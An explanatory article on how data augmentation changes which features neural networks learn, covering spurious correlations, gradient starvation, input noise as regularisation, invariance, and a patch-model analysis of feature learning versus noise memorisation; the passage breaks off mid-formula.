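# How data augmentation helps neural networks learn good features that are hard to learn

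## Good features, spurious features and the order in which networks learn them

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its training examples. With photographs, engineers flip the image left to right, shift or crop it by a few pixels, change its colours or add noise; some methods blend two photographs into one or paste a piece of one over another. This can improve accuracy a lot. *Understanding neural network training from the perspective of feature learning*, by Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-18, a common image-classifying network, was 90% accurate without augmentation, 96% with a basic recipe and 98% with an advanced one. The figures for a small vision transformer were 75%, 86% and 96%.

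People explain the gains from data augmentation in four ways. The first is that altered copies provide more data without further collection or labelling. The second is that they impose an invariance. For example, a network trained on a picture of a cat and its mirror image under the same label learns to give both the same answer. The third is that they smooth the learned function, since random changes to the inputs penalise a function that varies sharply around the training examples. The fourth is that they change what the network learns, because they alter which patterns in the data most influence training early on.

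Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that this change in what the network learns explains the benefit of augmentation better than invariance or extra data does. They cite evidence that networks trained with heavy shifting and rescaling can still classify an unfamiliar image differently when it moves by a single pixel, so the invariance is at best partial. They also ran an experiment in which they fixed the altered copies before training. When at least half the training set was original, so that no image had more than one altered copy, adding a copy helped nearly as much as adding a new photograph. One copy per image is too few to impose any general invariance. The result does not count against the extra-data explanation, though, because extra data would have much the same effect.

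### Cows on grass

Shen and colleagues illustrate their view with a model that detects whether a photograph contains a cow. In the training set, most cows stand on grass and most face right. A feature is a pattern in the input that a model can use to predict the label, and this training set offers at least three: the shape of a right-facing cow, the shape of a left-facing cow, and grass. The two cow shapes are good features because they indicate a cow both in the training set and elsewhere. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere, so a network that depends on it will fail on a cow in the desert. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give the textbook example of this failure, in which a model labels a cow on sand as a camel.

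Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on data from a different distribution than the training data. Barsbey and colleagues use it to define good and spurious features formally. They split an input x into a core part and a spurious part, where the distribution of the core part given the label, p(core | y), is the same in training and test, but p(spurious | y) differs. In pictures of cows, for example, the animals look alike in both sets but the backgrounds differ. Read literally, this definition is slightly too strict. If the test pictures come from a farm where most cows face left, p(core | y) changes too, even though a left-facing cow is still a cow. A looser definition works better for augmentation, in which a good feature indicates the correct label wherever it occurs, regardless of how often that is.

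Reliability is only half of the classification that Shen and colleagues propose. The other half is how much a feature contributes to the updates of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network by repeatedly nudging its weights in the direction that lowers its error. The right-facing cow is good and easy to learn: it is accurate, and most cow pictures push the weights towards it. The left-facing cow is good and hard to learn, equally accurate but with few pictures behind it. Grass is bad and easy to learn, and so is any random detail strong enough to dominate an image. (Features that are both bad and hard play no part, since the network never gets round to them.)

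According to Shen and colleagues, gradient descent fits the data with the easy features, good and bad, before it uses the hard ones. In the example, it would first learn right-facing cows and grass. A large network can then fit the few remaining photographs, such as one of a left-facing cow in a desert, through a speck of dust or a pattern of pixels found in no other picture. This noise memorisation brings the training error to zero but doesn't help on new photographs. On this account, a mirror flip helps by making left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones, and blurring helps by removing the fine texture of the grass.

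### Why learning slows once the examples fit

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average loss over the unaltered training set. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and a network output F, the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yF)), which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. The size of its slope, 1/(1 + exp(yF)), is each example's weight in the update. An untrained network outputs roughly zero, so every example starts with a weight of about one half. When yF reaches 5, the weight is below 0.007.

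Once a network classifies an example confidently, that example has little further effect on training. If grass is enough to classify a photograph of a cow confidently, the cow stops influencing the weights, even if the network has not learned to detect cows.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It studied a setting where every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain another, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the infrequent one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from a feature's frequency to its strength in general. They trained a small network on points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When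 the crescents are slightly further apart, so that a line just fits between them, the network uses the horizontal coordinate almost alone. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

They define starvation formally by comparing trained networks. Let s be the strength of each feature in the data and z the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if increasing sᵢ² reduces zⱼ. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength under cross-entropy loss. The proof covers linearised networks, which idealise very wide ones. In linearised networks the available features stay fixed and training only reweights them, so the proof shows how one feature crowds out another but not how a network forms a feature. Starvation isn't always harmful, because if the dominant feature still predicts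 the label at test time, starving the weaker ones protects against overfitting.

Networks can also ignore a useful feature when a simpler one is available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck, so either half could be used to predict the label. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but four standard architectures trained on the stacked images used only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged. In a synthetic version, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the complex features always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, so the bias reduced accuracy even without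 any shift in the data.

Ordinary training sets may differ from the stacked images, where the digit and photograph always indicate the same label and no training example requires the harder feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies cases where the spurious and good features sometimes indicate different labels. Simpler or more strongly correlated spurious features delayed learning of the good one, often by a great deal, but the network eventually learned it, even when the two features agreed in 99% of examples. In some cases the network learned both kinds side by side, without a distinct early phase for the spurious one. However, the main experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so the network could not rely on memorisation. On a fixed training set, the delay led to lower accuracy. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether some examples require the good feature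 and whether the network can memorise those examples before it learns the feature.

The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns features one at a time from the strongest down, whereas Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of each update across directions, learns them at an equal rate. Learning the strongest feature first helps if that feature is good. They trained networks with each optimiser on handwritten digits with one extra pixel that encoded the label. When the pixel was dim, the networks trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer and did better on digits without the pixel, while Muon had both advantages when the pixel was bright.

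### Three meanings of "hard to learn"

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an easy or a hard feature, as Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge, and Qiu and colleagues complain of "drastically different notions" in the literature. Even "feature" has no general definition, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is why so many demonstrations use artificial images. Theories of augmentation need to distinguish at least three meanings of these terms.

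A feature can be rare, like the left-facing cow, or faint, like a cow that fills a few pale pixels in every picture. In the simple model that Shen and colleagues analyse, a network learns a feature at a speed proportional to the share of examples that contain it, the square of its magnitude, and a factor that grows with the network's current response. Halving the frequency therefore halves the speed, while halving the magnitude cuts it to a quarter or less.

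Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested the effect of a feature's magnitude separately from its reliability. They gave networks a good feature that was right 90% of the time and a spurious one that was right 85% of the time but was 64 times larger. The networks relied on the spurious feature more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. A ResNet-18 given coloured shapes also favoured the larger shape, even when it was less reliable. This may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds over the objects in front of them. Hermann and colleagues criticise the notion of "strength" in Pezeshki's theory for combining reliability with ease of extraction.

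A feature can also be hard to learn because it is complex, even if it is bright and present in every image. Shah and colleagues measure complexity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. Qiu and colleagues measure it by how long gradient-based training takes, and their examples show how much this time can depend on a function's structure. Learning whether a set of bits contains an even or odd number of −1s takes time exponential in the number of bits, whereas a "staircase" function of the same bits, in which learning each simpler term helps with the next, takes only polynomial time.

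There are other notions of simplicity bias, such as a tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, and they do not reduce to one another. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn disproportionately common patterns first, and that common patterns in nature tend to be simple. Complex patterns would then be learned later partly because they are rarer. A spurious feature is also not always simpler than a good one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which more data helps a network reject a trivial spurious feature, and others in which a small data set keeps it from learning complicated, unreliable cues from the surroundings.

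These differences affect which augmentations help. For example, flipping images makes left-facing cows more common in the training data, but it doesn't make a faint cow easier to detect.

### The patch model

Several theories of augmentation use a mathematical setting from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, works better than using any single one. They argue that a class usually has several good features. A car has headlights, wheels and windows, any of which is enough to identify it, but a car seen head-on may show no wheels.

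Suppose each class has two features. Both appear in 80% of examples, only the first in another 10%, and only the second in the last 10%. A network starting from random weights soon learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. Those examples then add almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing feature, so it memorises them through their noise. Training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 90%. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest in passing that random cropping might force a network to learn more of the features, and *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) builds on the same assumption about the data. Some evidence suggests that real images have redundant features like these. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on an eighth of the channels in a middle layer of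 a wide ResNet, accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, fell only from 81.2% to 80.1%, though a narrower network lost about five points.

Shen and colleagues cut the model down to two classes. An input is a set of patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch holds a good feature in the form yvₖ, where y is the label and vₖ is one of K fixed directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Feature k appears with probability ρₖ, so a rare feature is one with a small ρₖ. Another patch holds Gaussian noise ξ, a random vector of length about σ that differs from example to example. The rest is background. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses:

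F(x) = Σ ψ(w · xₚ), summed over all filters w and all patches p.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss adjusts the filters. The function ψ is close to z^q/q, with q at least 3, for small positive responses and close to a straight line for large ones, so a filter that barely responds to a patch contributes almost nothing.

This network can fit a training example in two ways. A filter proportional to v₁ + … + v_K responds to the good feature in any example, old or new. A filter proportional to y₁ξ₁ + … + yₙξₙ, the sum of the n training examples' noise vectors with their labels as signs, also classifies the training set almost perfectly, so training accuracy looks the same with either filter. The second filter works on the training set because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so each example's noise matches its own term in the sum and barely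 overlaps with the others. The noise in a new example matches none of the terms, so the filter classifies new examples no better than chance.

Whether the network learns feature k or memorises noise depends on which it does faster. Early in training, the response to the feature grows in proportion to ρₖ, because every example that contains it pushes the filter in the same direction. The response to one example's noise grows in proportion to σ²/n, because only that example pushes the filter towards its noise, though the noise vector may be long. The response to noise also starts larger when σ is large. Shen and colleagues find that the network memorises the noise before it learns the feature if ρₖ is far below σᵠ/n, that is, if far fewer than σᵠ training examples contain the feature. With σ = 3 and q = 3, the threshold is around 27 examples, ignoring constants.

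In this model, a spurious feature is a direction that appears more often with one label than with the other, and the network learns it at a speed that depends on the difference between the two frequencies. Shen and colleagues sketch this case without proving it. Their proofs require d to be much larger than n² and cover training only until the network fits every example with some margin. They do not rule out that the network would learn the rare features later, though the gradients should be small by then.

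Shen and colleagues also prove that augmentation which makes all the features equally common lets the network learn them all. Like many theorems about augmentation, theirs bounds the error on new examples from the training distribution, which can differ greatly from the OOD error. Suppose that 10% of the images show left-facing animals and the network guesses on those. It errs on 5% of new images from the same source, but on half of the images from a farm where every animal faces left. Learning the rare feature reduces both error rates.

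A network that relies on grass to recognize cows scores well on further photographs from the same source, since most cows there also stand on grass, but it can fail on cows elsewhere. Researchers therefore often sort the test images by label and background and report the accuracy for the group with the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. Here that group is perhaps cows on sand. An augmentation that blurs out the grass may raise accuracy on that group even if it leaves ordinary test accuracy unchanged or lowers it.

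## Random noise on the inputs: augmentation as smoothing

Adding random noise to every input, unlike blurring out the grass, doesn't require anyone to know which feature is spurious. Its theory is among the oldest in the field. In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) pointed out that a network trained on noisy copies in effect learns a blurred target function, averaged over the noise, but that training must present the examples many more times before the noise averages out. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) worked out which functions this blurring penalises.

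### A penalty on steep functions

Take a network with one output F(x), a target y and the squared loss (F(x) − y)². At each training step, add to the input a random vector ξ whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance τ². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

F(x + ξ) ≈ F(x) + ξ · ∇F(x) + ½ ξᵀH(x)ξ,

where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Now put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ vanish because the noise has mean zero, and products of two different coordinates vanish because they are independent. To order τ², this leaves

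average loss ≈ (F(x) − y)² + τ²‖∇F(x)‖² + τ²(F(x) − y) ΔF(x),

where ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²F/∂xᵢ².

The middle term penalises functions that change steeply around the training examples. The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Webb published an expansion of this kind in 1993, and Bishop later showed that the last term doesn't matter at the minimum. Without noise, the best F(x) is the average label of examples at x, and adding noise shifts it by an amount of order τ². Averaged over the labels, the last term multiplies this shift by another τ², so it is negligible next to the middle one. Training on noisy inputs therefore leads to the same function as training on clean inputs with the penalty τ²‖∇F‖².

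The argument assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to represent the best function. It also applies only at the end of training, because early on F(x) can be far from the average label, and then the last term need not be small.

Bishop derives a similar penalty for cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability and a is the score that the logistic function turns into p, the penalty is proportional to p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². Both the penalty and an example's weight in the gradient almost disappear when the network already classifies that example confidently.

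The gradient penalty is larger when the function relies on faint features. The function needs a slope of 1 to move its output from −1 to +1 using a feature that varies between −1 and +1. If the feature varies only between −0.1 and +0.1, the slope has to be 10 and the penalty is a hundred times larger.

### A faint good feature beside a strong spurious one

For a linear model F(x) = w · x, the gradient is w and the second derivatives are zero, so the result is exact for noise of any size. Input noise adds τ²‖w‖² to the average loss. This is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard way to keep a linear model's coefficients small.

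Suppose a model has two independent features with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01. With plentiful data, least squares sets each coefficient to the feature's covariance with the label divided by its variance v. Adding independent noise of variance τ² to each feature doesn't change the covariance but raises the variance to v + τ², which multiplies the coefficient by v/(v + τ²). With τ² = 0.1, the factors are 1/1.1 = 0.91 for the strong feature and 0.01/0.11 = 0.09 for the faint one. If the true label is x₁ + 10x₂, so that both features contribute equally to its variance, the mean squared error on clean inputs rises from 0 to 0.83, and 99% of that comes from the faint feature.

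The factor v/(v + τ²) depends on how much a feature varies, not on whether it is good. This does more harm when the strong feature is spurious and correlated with the good one. Suppose the label is +1 for a cow and −1 otherwise. The first coordinate represents grass and is +1 or −1, matching the label in 90% of training examples. The second represents the cow and is +0.1 or −0.1, always matching the label in sign. On clean data, least squares gives grass a coefficient of 0 and the cow a coefficient of 10, and classifies every example correctly. After training with noise of variance 0.1 on both coordinates, grass contributes ±0.70 to the output and the cow only ±0.04. The model now misclassifies every example where grass and cow disagree, so its worst-group accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

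The training data supports what the model learned. Noise reduces the accuracy of the cow coordinate alone from 100% to 62% on the noisy copies, while grass stays almost as reliable as before.

Adding noise only to the spurious coordinate has the opposite effect. In the first example, noise of variance 10 on the strong feature alone multiplies its coefficient by 0.09 and leaves the faint feature's coefficient unchanged. In the cow example, if noise of variance 10 is added to the grass on top of the uniform noise of variance 0.1, grass contributes ±0.066 and the cow ±0.086. The cow's contribution is now just large enough to classify every example correctly. Extra noise of variance 5 would be too little. To get this benefit, an engineer has to know which coordinate is spurious and randomise it heavily.

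### Changing the shape of the data

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, extend the calculation from noise to other random augmentations of a linear model. Assume that the altered copies of each example average out to the original. Let C be the covariance of the copies around their originals, averaged over the training set. The augmented squared loss is then the ordinary loss plus n wᵀCw, and its minimum is

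w = (XᵀX + nC)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the n training examples. Directions in which the augmentation moves the examples a lot receive a large penalty.

Multiplying every example by C^(−1/2), which shrinks the directions that the augmentation disturbs most, and then applying ridge regression with a penalty of fixed strength n gives the same solution. The transformation changes the data's covariance from Σ to C^(−1/2)ΣC^(−1/2). Lin and colleagues therefore attribute two effects to augmentation: it adds ridge regularisation, and it changes how much the data varies in each direction relative to the others. Equal noise on every coordinate produces only the first effect, but correlated noise can produce any quadratic penalty, including one that falls on a single spurious coordinate.

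Random masking sets each coordinate to zero with probability β and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. Its covariance C is diagonal, with entries proportional to each feature's variance, so the transformation gives all features the same variance. In the first example, masking with β = 0.1 multiplies the coefficients of both the faint and the strong feature by 0.9. In the cow example, masking half of the coordinates leaves contributions of ±0.24 from grass and ±0.40 from the cow, so the model still classifies every example correctly. Random masking and random noise therefore have opposite effects on which feature dominates, even though both look like indiscriminate corruption.

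Equalising the features has a drawback when there are more features than examples. Lin and colleagues split the error into variance, which is due to the particular training sample, and bias, which remains after averaging over samples. Masking reduces variance more than Gaussian noise does, but it increases bias much more, because strong directions lose their advantage over a large number of weak ones. This mostly harms regression, because classification depends only on the sign of the output, which stays the same if every coefficient is halved. Masking a small random block of coordinates has about the same effect as masking the same share of them independently.

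Lin and colleagues also consider masking at two rates, one for the features that determine the label and one for the rest. Masking the label-determining features less than the others reduces the bias. If they are masked more, the guarantee on bias becomes no better than that for a model that always outputs zero. This resembles the advice to randomise the grass and spare the cow, but their classification theorem assumes that the feature behind the label is independent of all the others, so the irrelevant features carry no information about the label, whereas spurious features would be correlated with it. The theorem also assumes that the test examples come from the original training distribution.

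A related account uses kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. A classifier can use a kernel to label a new example by its similarity to the training examples. Lin and colleagues report that Dao and colleagues (2019) modelled a chain of augmentations as a random process and connected the best possible classifier to a kernel that depends on the augmentation. Dao and colleagues also showed that some augmentations act approximately as a penalty that depends on the data, but they did not calculate how much this improves accuracy.

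### Averaging over mirror images

The invariance account starts from symmetry instead of noise. A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives another transformation in the set. The rotations of an image form a group, and so do a mirror flip and the transformation that leaves the image unchanged. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions, and an invariant function gives the same output for every image in an orbit.

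Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2020), whose work both Lin and colleagues and later authors build on, explain the benefit of augmentation as averaging over orbits. Suppose that transformed images are exactly as common as the originals. Let f(x) be any quantity computed from an example, such as its contribution to the gradient, and let f̄(x) be its average over the orbit of x. Then f̄ has the same mean as f, and

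Var(f̄) = Var(f) − (average variance of f within an orbit).

If f is 3 for a photograph and 1 for its mirror image, averaging gives 2 for both, and the difference between them no longer adds to the randomness of training. In this case, augmentation reduces variance without adding bias.

The theorem assumes that transformed images are as common as the originals. The cow photographs violate this assumption because most of the animals face right, so flipping the images changes the distribution. Shen and colleagues' account predicts a large gain in this case. Averaging can still reduce variance here, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it adds no bias. Even with exact symmetry, averaging may not help models that fit their training data perfectly. Lin and colleagues cite studies of kernel methods that fit perfectly, in which invariance improves accuracy in some settings and reduces it in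 others.

### Moving a photograph by one pixel

If invariance explains the gains, small shifts should not affect the predictions of networks trained on shifted images. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They moved each photograph by one pixel and checked whether the predicted class changed. With crops like those used in training, the predictions of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed on 5% to 14% of images. When Azulay and Weiss shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the same networks' predictions changed on 11% to 29% of images.

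One cause is the architecture. Convolutional networks repeatedly discard some of their intermediate responses, for example by keeping every second one, and shifting the image by one pixel changes which ones they keep. In InceptionResNetV2 these steps together keep one position in 60 along each axis, so only one shift in 3,600 is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged.

The other cause is that training on shifted copies rewards invariance only on the training images. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame, and almost every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet is shown in a close-up of its face. A network can therefore reach zero training error by being invariant only for close-ups. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test image was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical images,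 but it did change the prediction nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with crops like those used in training. On CIFAR-10, extra augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes and positions it covered.

Larger training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, image models trained on very large collections. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's predicted class 2.4% of the time, and the worst one-pixel shift changed it for 6.6% of images. The models' internal representations were less stable than the predictions. When Shifman and Weiss used them to find the most similar image among 1,300 of the same class, the worst one-pixel shift changed the result for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP.

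These results count against the invariance account for OOD generalisation, since the learned invariance is weakest on unfamiliar images. The account could still hold for ordinary test sets, where most photographs are typical and the networks are nearly invariant. Azulay and Weiss also built a small network that discards no responses and is exactly invariant to shifts. Exact invariance made little difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10, where this network scored about 80% and a comparable network without exact invariance scored about the same.

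### Less variance, but further from the original data

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of the older theories. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) studies networks whose early layers are random or frozen, so that training adjusts only the last layer. Its formula for the test error covers augmentations whose copies do not average out to the original, including ones that alter the label. In the simplest case, augmentation again adds a direction-dependent penalty to the ridge penalty, but the directions are those of the network's internal features rather than its raw inputs. Augmentation helps when it mostly disturbs directions that carry little information about the label.

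In their simulations, augmentation added less bias than the pessimistic view suggests. They replaced random coordinates of each input with noise and trained on features that did not match those behind the labels. Variance fell, and bias barely rose until the augmentation became unrealistically strong, because the mismatched features already caused a lot of bias. When data was scarce, noise, masking and a mixture of both also reduced the error in filling in the missing centre of handwritten digits, again mostly by lowering variance.

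Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bound the gap between the loss on new, unaltered examples and the loss on the augmented training set. With m examples and n random transformations of each, the bound is proportional to

√(2 KL) + √(2 I(S; W)/m) + average of √(2 I(E; W)/n).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the original distribution is from the augmented one. I(S; W) is the information that the learned weights W contain about the training set S, and I(E; W), calculated for each example, is the information they contain about the randomly drawn transformations E. Stronger augmentation should reduce I(S; W), because the weights depend less on individual examples, and increase the other two terms.

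Bouyahia and colleagues conclude that moderate augmentation is best. In a Gaussian example that they solve exactly, the terms move in the predicted directions. Their experiments with rotated and shifted images are better evidence for the drawback of augmentation than for its benefit. The estimated bound rose steadily as augmentation got stronger, the KL term dominated, and the two information terms changed little.

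The KL term also limits what the bound implies for spurious features. Replacing the grass behind every cow with random scenery takes the training data far from the original photographs, which worsens the bound. Yet a network may need such training data to recognise cows in a desert. The KL term disappears if the test images come from the augmented distribution, but the bound still does not cover a third distribution, such as photographs from a new farm.

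### What fixed features leave out

Linear and random-feature models, like linearised networks, only reweight fixed features. With the squared loss and a positive penalty in every direction, they have a single best set of weights. Gradient descent reaches it whichever feature it fits first, so the order affects how long training takes but not the final model. A network that forms its own features can end up with different ones depending on which it learns first, because examples it already fits stop influencing the weights.

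Fixed-feature theories also treat some rare and faint features alike. A cow feature of size 0.1 in every example and one of size 1 in 1% of examples both have a variance of 0.01, and uniform noise of variance 0.1 multiplies either coefficient by 0.09. But in the patch model, the network learns the faint feature more slowly because the network's filters respond to it more weakly. We can use the covariance of the data to calculate how strongly a penalty will shrink an existing left-facing cow detector, but not to predict whether gradient descent will learn one.

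## Flips that turn common features into rare ones

For the patch model, Shen and colleagues predict which features a network will learn by calculating how long gradient descent takes to learn a feature and how long it takes to memorise the noise in a single example. Flipping the images changes both times.

### Augmentation as a permutation of features

Shen and colleagues represent augmentation by K − 1 transformations that cycle the K good features of the patch model. The first turns v₁ into v₂, v₂ into v₃ and so on, with v_K becoming v₁. The second moves every feature two places along, and the rest continue the pattern. None of them changes the label. The augmented training set contains the n original examples and all their transformed copies, which makes nK examples in total. Each feature appears in exactly n of these, however rare it was in the original set.

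With two features there is only one transformation, and a mirror flip is an example. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 photographs show right-facing animals and 10 show left-facing ones. Adding the mirror image of every photograph gives 2,000 photographs, with 1,000 animals facing each way. Of the 1,000 left-facing animals, 990 are flipped right-facing ones.

The transformation must also change the noise. Shen and colleagues assume that it rearranges the d coordinates of a patch and leaves none in place. They prove that the rearranged noise vector is almost perpendicular to the original, so a filter that has memorised the noise in a photograph hardly responds to the noise in its mirror image. The proof sorts the coordinates into three groups, chosen so that within each group the rearranged noise is independent of the original, and applies the usual bound for independent random vectors. Because the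 noise vectors are almost perpendicular, Shen and colleagues can treat the nK examples like independent ones, even though the copies depend on the originals. Morisset and colleagues allow much more general dependence between copies, but only for networks in which training adjusts the last layer alone.

### The time to learn a feature and the time to memorise noise

Let w be the filter with the largest initial response to feature k, and let g = w · vₖ be that response. The initial weights are random with standard deviation σ₀, so g starts at about σ₀, a small number. The network's output is close to zero at first, which gives every example a weight of one half. Each example that contains feature k then increases g at a rate equal to its weight times the slope of the activation function ψ. The other examples barely affect g, because their features are at right angles to vₖ and their noise nearly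 is. For small responses the slope of ψ is g^(q−1), so averaging over the training set, where a share ρₖ of the examples contain feature k, gives

dg/dt = ½ ρₖ g^(q−1).

With q = 3, a response that has doubled grows four times as fast. To solve the equation, note that g^(2−q) falls at the constant rate ½(q − 2)ρₖ. It starts at 1/σ₀^(q−2), which is large, and it must fall to about 1 for the network to respond strongly to the feature. Ignoring constant factors, this takes a time of

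1/(σ₀^(q−2) ρₖ).

The calculation for noise is similar. Let h be the largest response of any filter to the noise vector ξ of one example, multiplied by the example's label. Since ξ has length about σ, h starts at about σ₀σ instead of σ₀. Only one of the n examples contains this noise, but the push from that example is proportional to the squared length of ξ. Therefore

dh/dt = ½ (σ²/n) h^(q−1),

and the network memorises the example after a time of

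n/(σ² (σ₀σ)^(q−2)) = n/(σ₀^(q−2) σᵠ).

The factor σ₀^(q−2) appears in both times and cancels when we compare them. Memorisation is faster if ρₖ is far below σᵠ/n, which corresponds to the threshold of about σᵠ examples per feature. The calculation ignores the small overlaps of each noise vector with the features and with other examples' noise vectors. Shen and colleagues show that this is safe if ρₖ is much larger than σᵠ/√d and √d is much larger than n.

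Suppose that σᵠ = 30 and that 1% of the photographs show left-facing animals. The table gives the times in units of 1/σ₀^(q−2), again ignoring constants.

| Training set | Left-facing share | Time to learn the left-facing view | Time to memorise a photograph | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs | 1% | 100 | 33 | Memorisation |
| 2,000 photographs | 1% | 100 | 67 | Memorisation |
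| 4,000 photographs | 1% | 100 | 133 | Learning |
| 1,000 photographs and their mirror images | 50% | 2 | 67 | Learning |

Collecting more photographs from the same source helps slowly because the left-facing share stays at 1%. The extra photographs only delay memorisation, so the order changes only above 3,000 photographs, when the set includes more than 30 left-facing animals. Flipping the first 1,000 photographs provides 1,000 left-facing animals at once. In this model, flipping a photograph of a right-facing cow can therefore help far more than adding a new photograph of one.

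In their conference slides, Shen and colleagues say augmentation helps by increasing the share of the rare features and by altering the noise, which increases the effective number of examples. In the table, the larger share alone would be enough (2 against 33), but the slower memorisation from altering the noise would not be enough alone (100 against 67).

In the illustrative parameters that Shen and colleagues give for their theorems, augmentation helps mainly by slowing memorisation. The common feature appears in half of the examples, and the rare features share the other half equally. For d = 10¹⁰, their formulas give about 2,000 examples, four features and σᵠ = 1,000. Each rare feature appears in a sixth of the examples and takes 6 units to learn, while memorisation takes 2. Augmentation raises each rare feature's share to a quarter, which reduces its learning time only to 4 units. The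 network learns the rare features first because augmentation also increases the memorisation time to 8 units.

### The two theorems

Shen and colleagues turn this calculation into a pair of theorems, one for standard training and one for the augmented set. Both rest on these assumptions, where "≪" means "much smaller than" as d grows:

- The exponent q of the activation function is at least 3, and the number of filters C is proportional to log d.
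- One feature appears in a fixed share of the examples. Every other feature is rare, with nρₖ ≪ σᵠ.
- The noise is strong, but not too strong for the size of the training set: 1 ≪ σᵠ ≪ n.
- The initial weights are small, with σ₀ ≪ 1/σ.
- The dimension is very high: nK ≪ (σ₀σ)^(q−1) √d.

Training uses gradient descent on the whole training set at once, with a small step size η. It stops at the first step where the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin yF that is at least constant, up to logarithmic factors.

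Theorem 3 covers standard training, which reaches this point after about n/(ησ₀^(q−2)σᵠ) steps. Up to then, the network has learned none of the rare features. With high probability, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at least

(½ − O(1/√C)) (ρ₂ + … + ρ_K),

so it does little better than guess on any example with a rare feature. With the illustrative parameters, rare features account for half of all examples. The network classifies the training set perfectly but errs on about a quarter of new examples.

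By Theorem 4, the network fits the augmented set after about K/(ησ₀^(q−2)) steps. With high probability, its error rate is then close to zero, at most nK divided by a polynomial in d.

The network in Theorem 4 learns all K features, but its responses to the noise in new images stay close to their random starting values, which differ between an image and its transformed copy. It therefore lacks the general invariance to the transformation assumed in the symmetry account. Shen and colleagues similarly expect that, in practice, a network trained with flips may detect cows equally well in both orientations but still give different outputs for a picture without a cow and its mirror image.

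### Why linear models need flips less

The way g grows explains why the network misses the rare feature so completely. For q = 3, the solution of the growth equation is

g(t) = σ₀/(1 − t/T),

where T is the time at which the network would learn the feature. Almost all of the growth happens close to T. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the network memorises the left-facing ones after a third of that time, when g has risen only from σ₀ to 1.5σ₀. On a new left-facing photograph, the activation function cubes this response, but it also cubes the response to the photograph's noise, which is around 3σ₀ and can have either sign. The noise therefore affects the output roughly nine times as much as the feature does, and the prediction is close to a coin toss.

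A linear model has a constant slope, so its responses to the feature and to the noise grow side by side from the start. Shen and colleagues calculate the linear classifier that separates the training examples with the widest margin, which gradient descent can find. If nₖ examples contain feature k, the classifier gives it a coefficient of about

nₖ/(nₖ + σ²),

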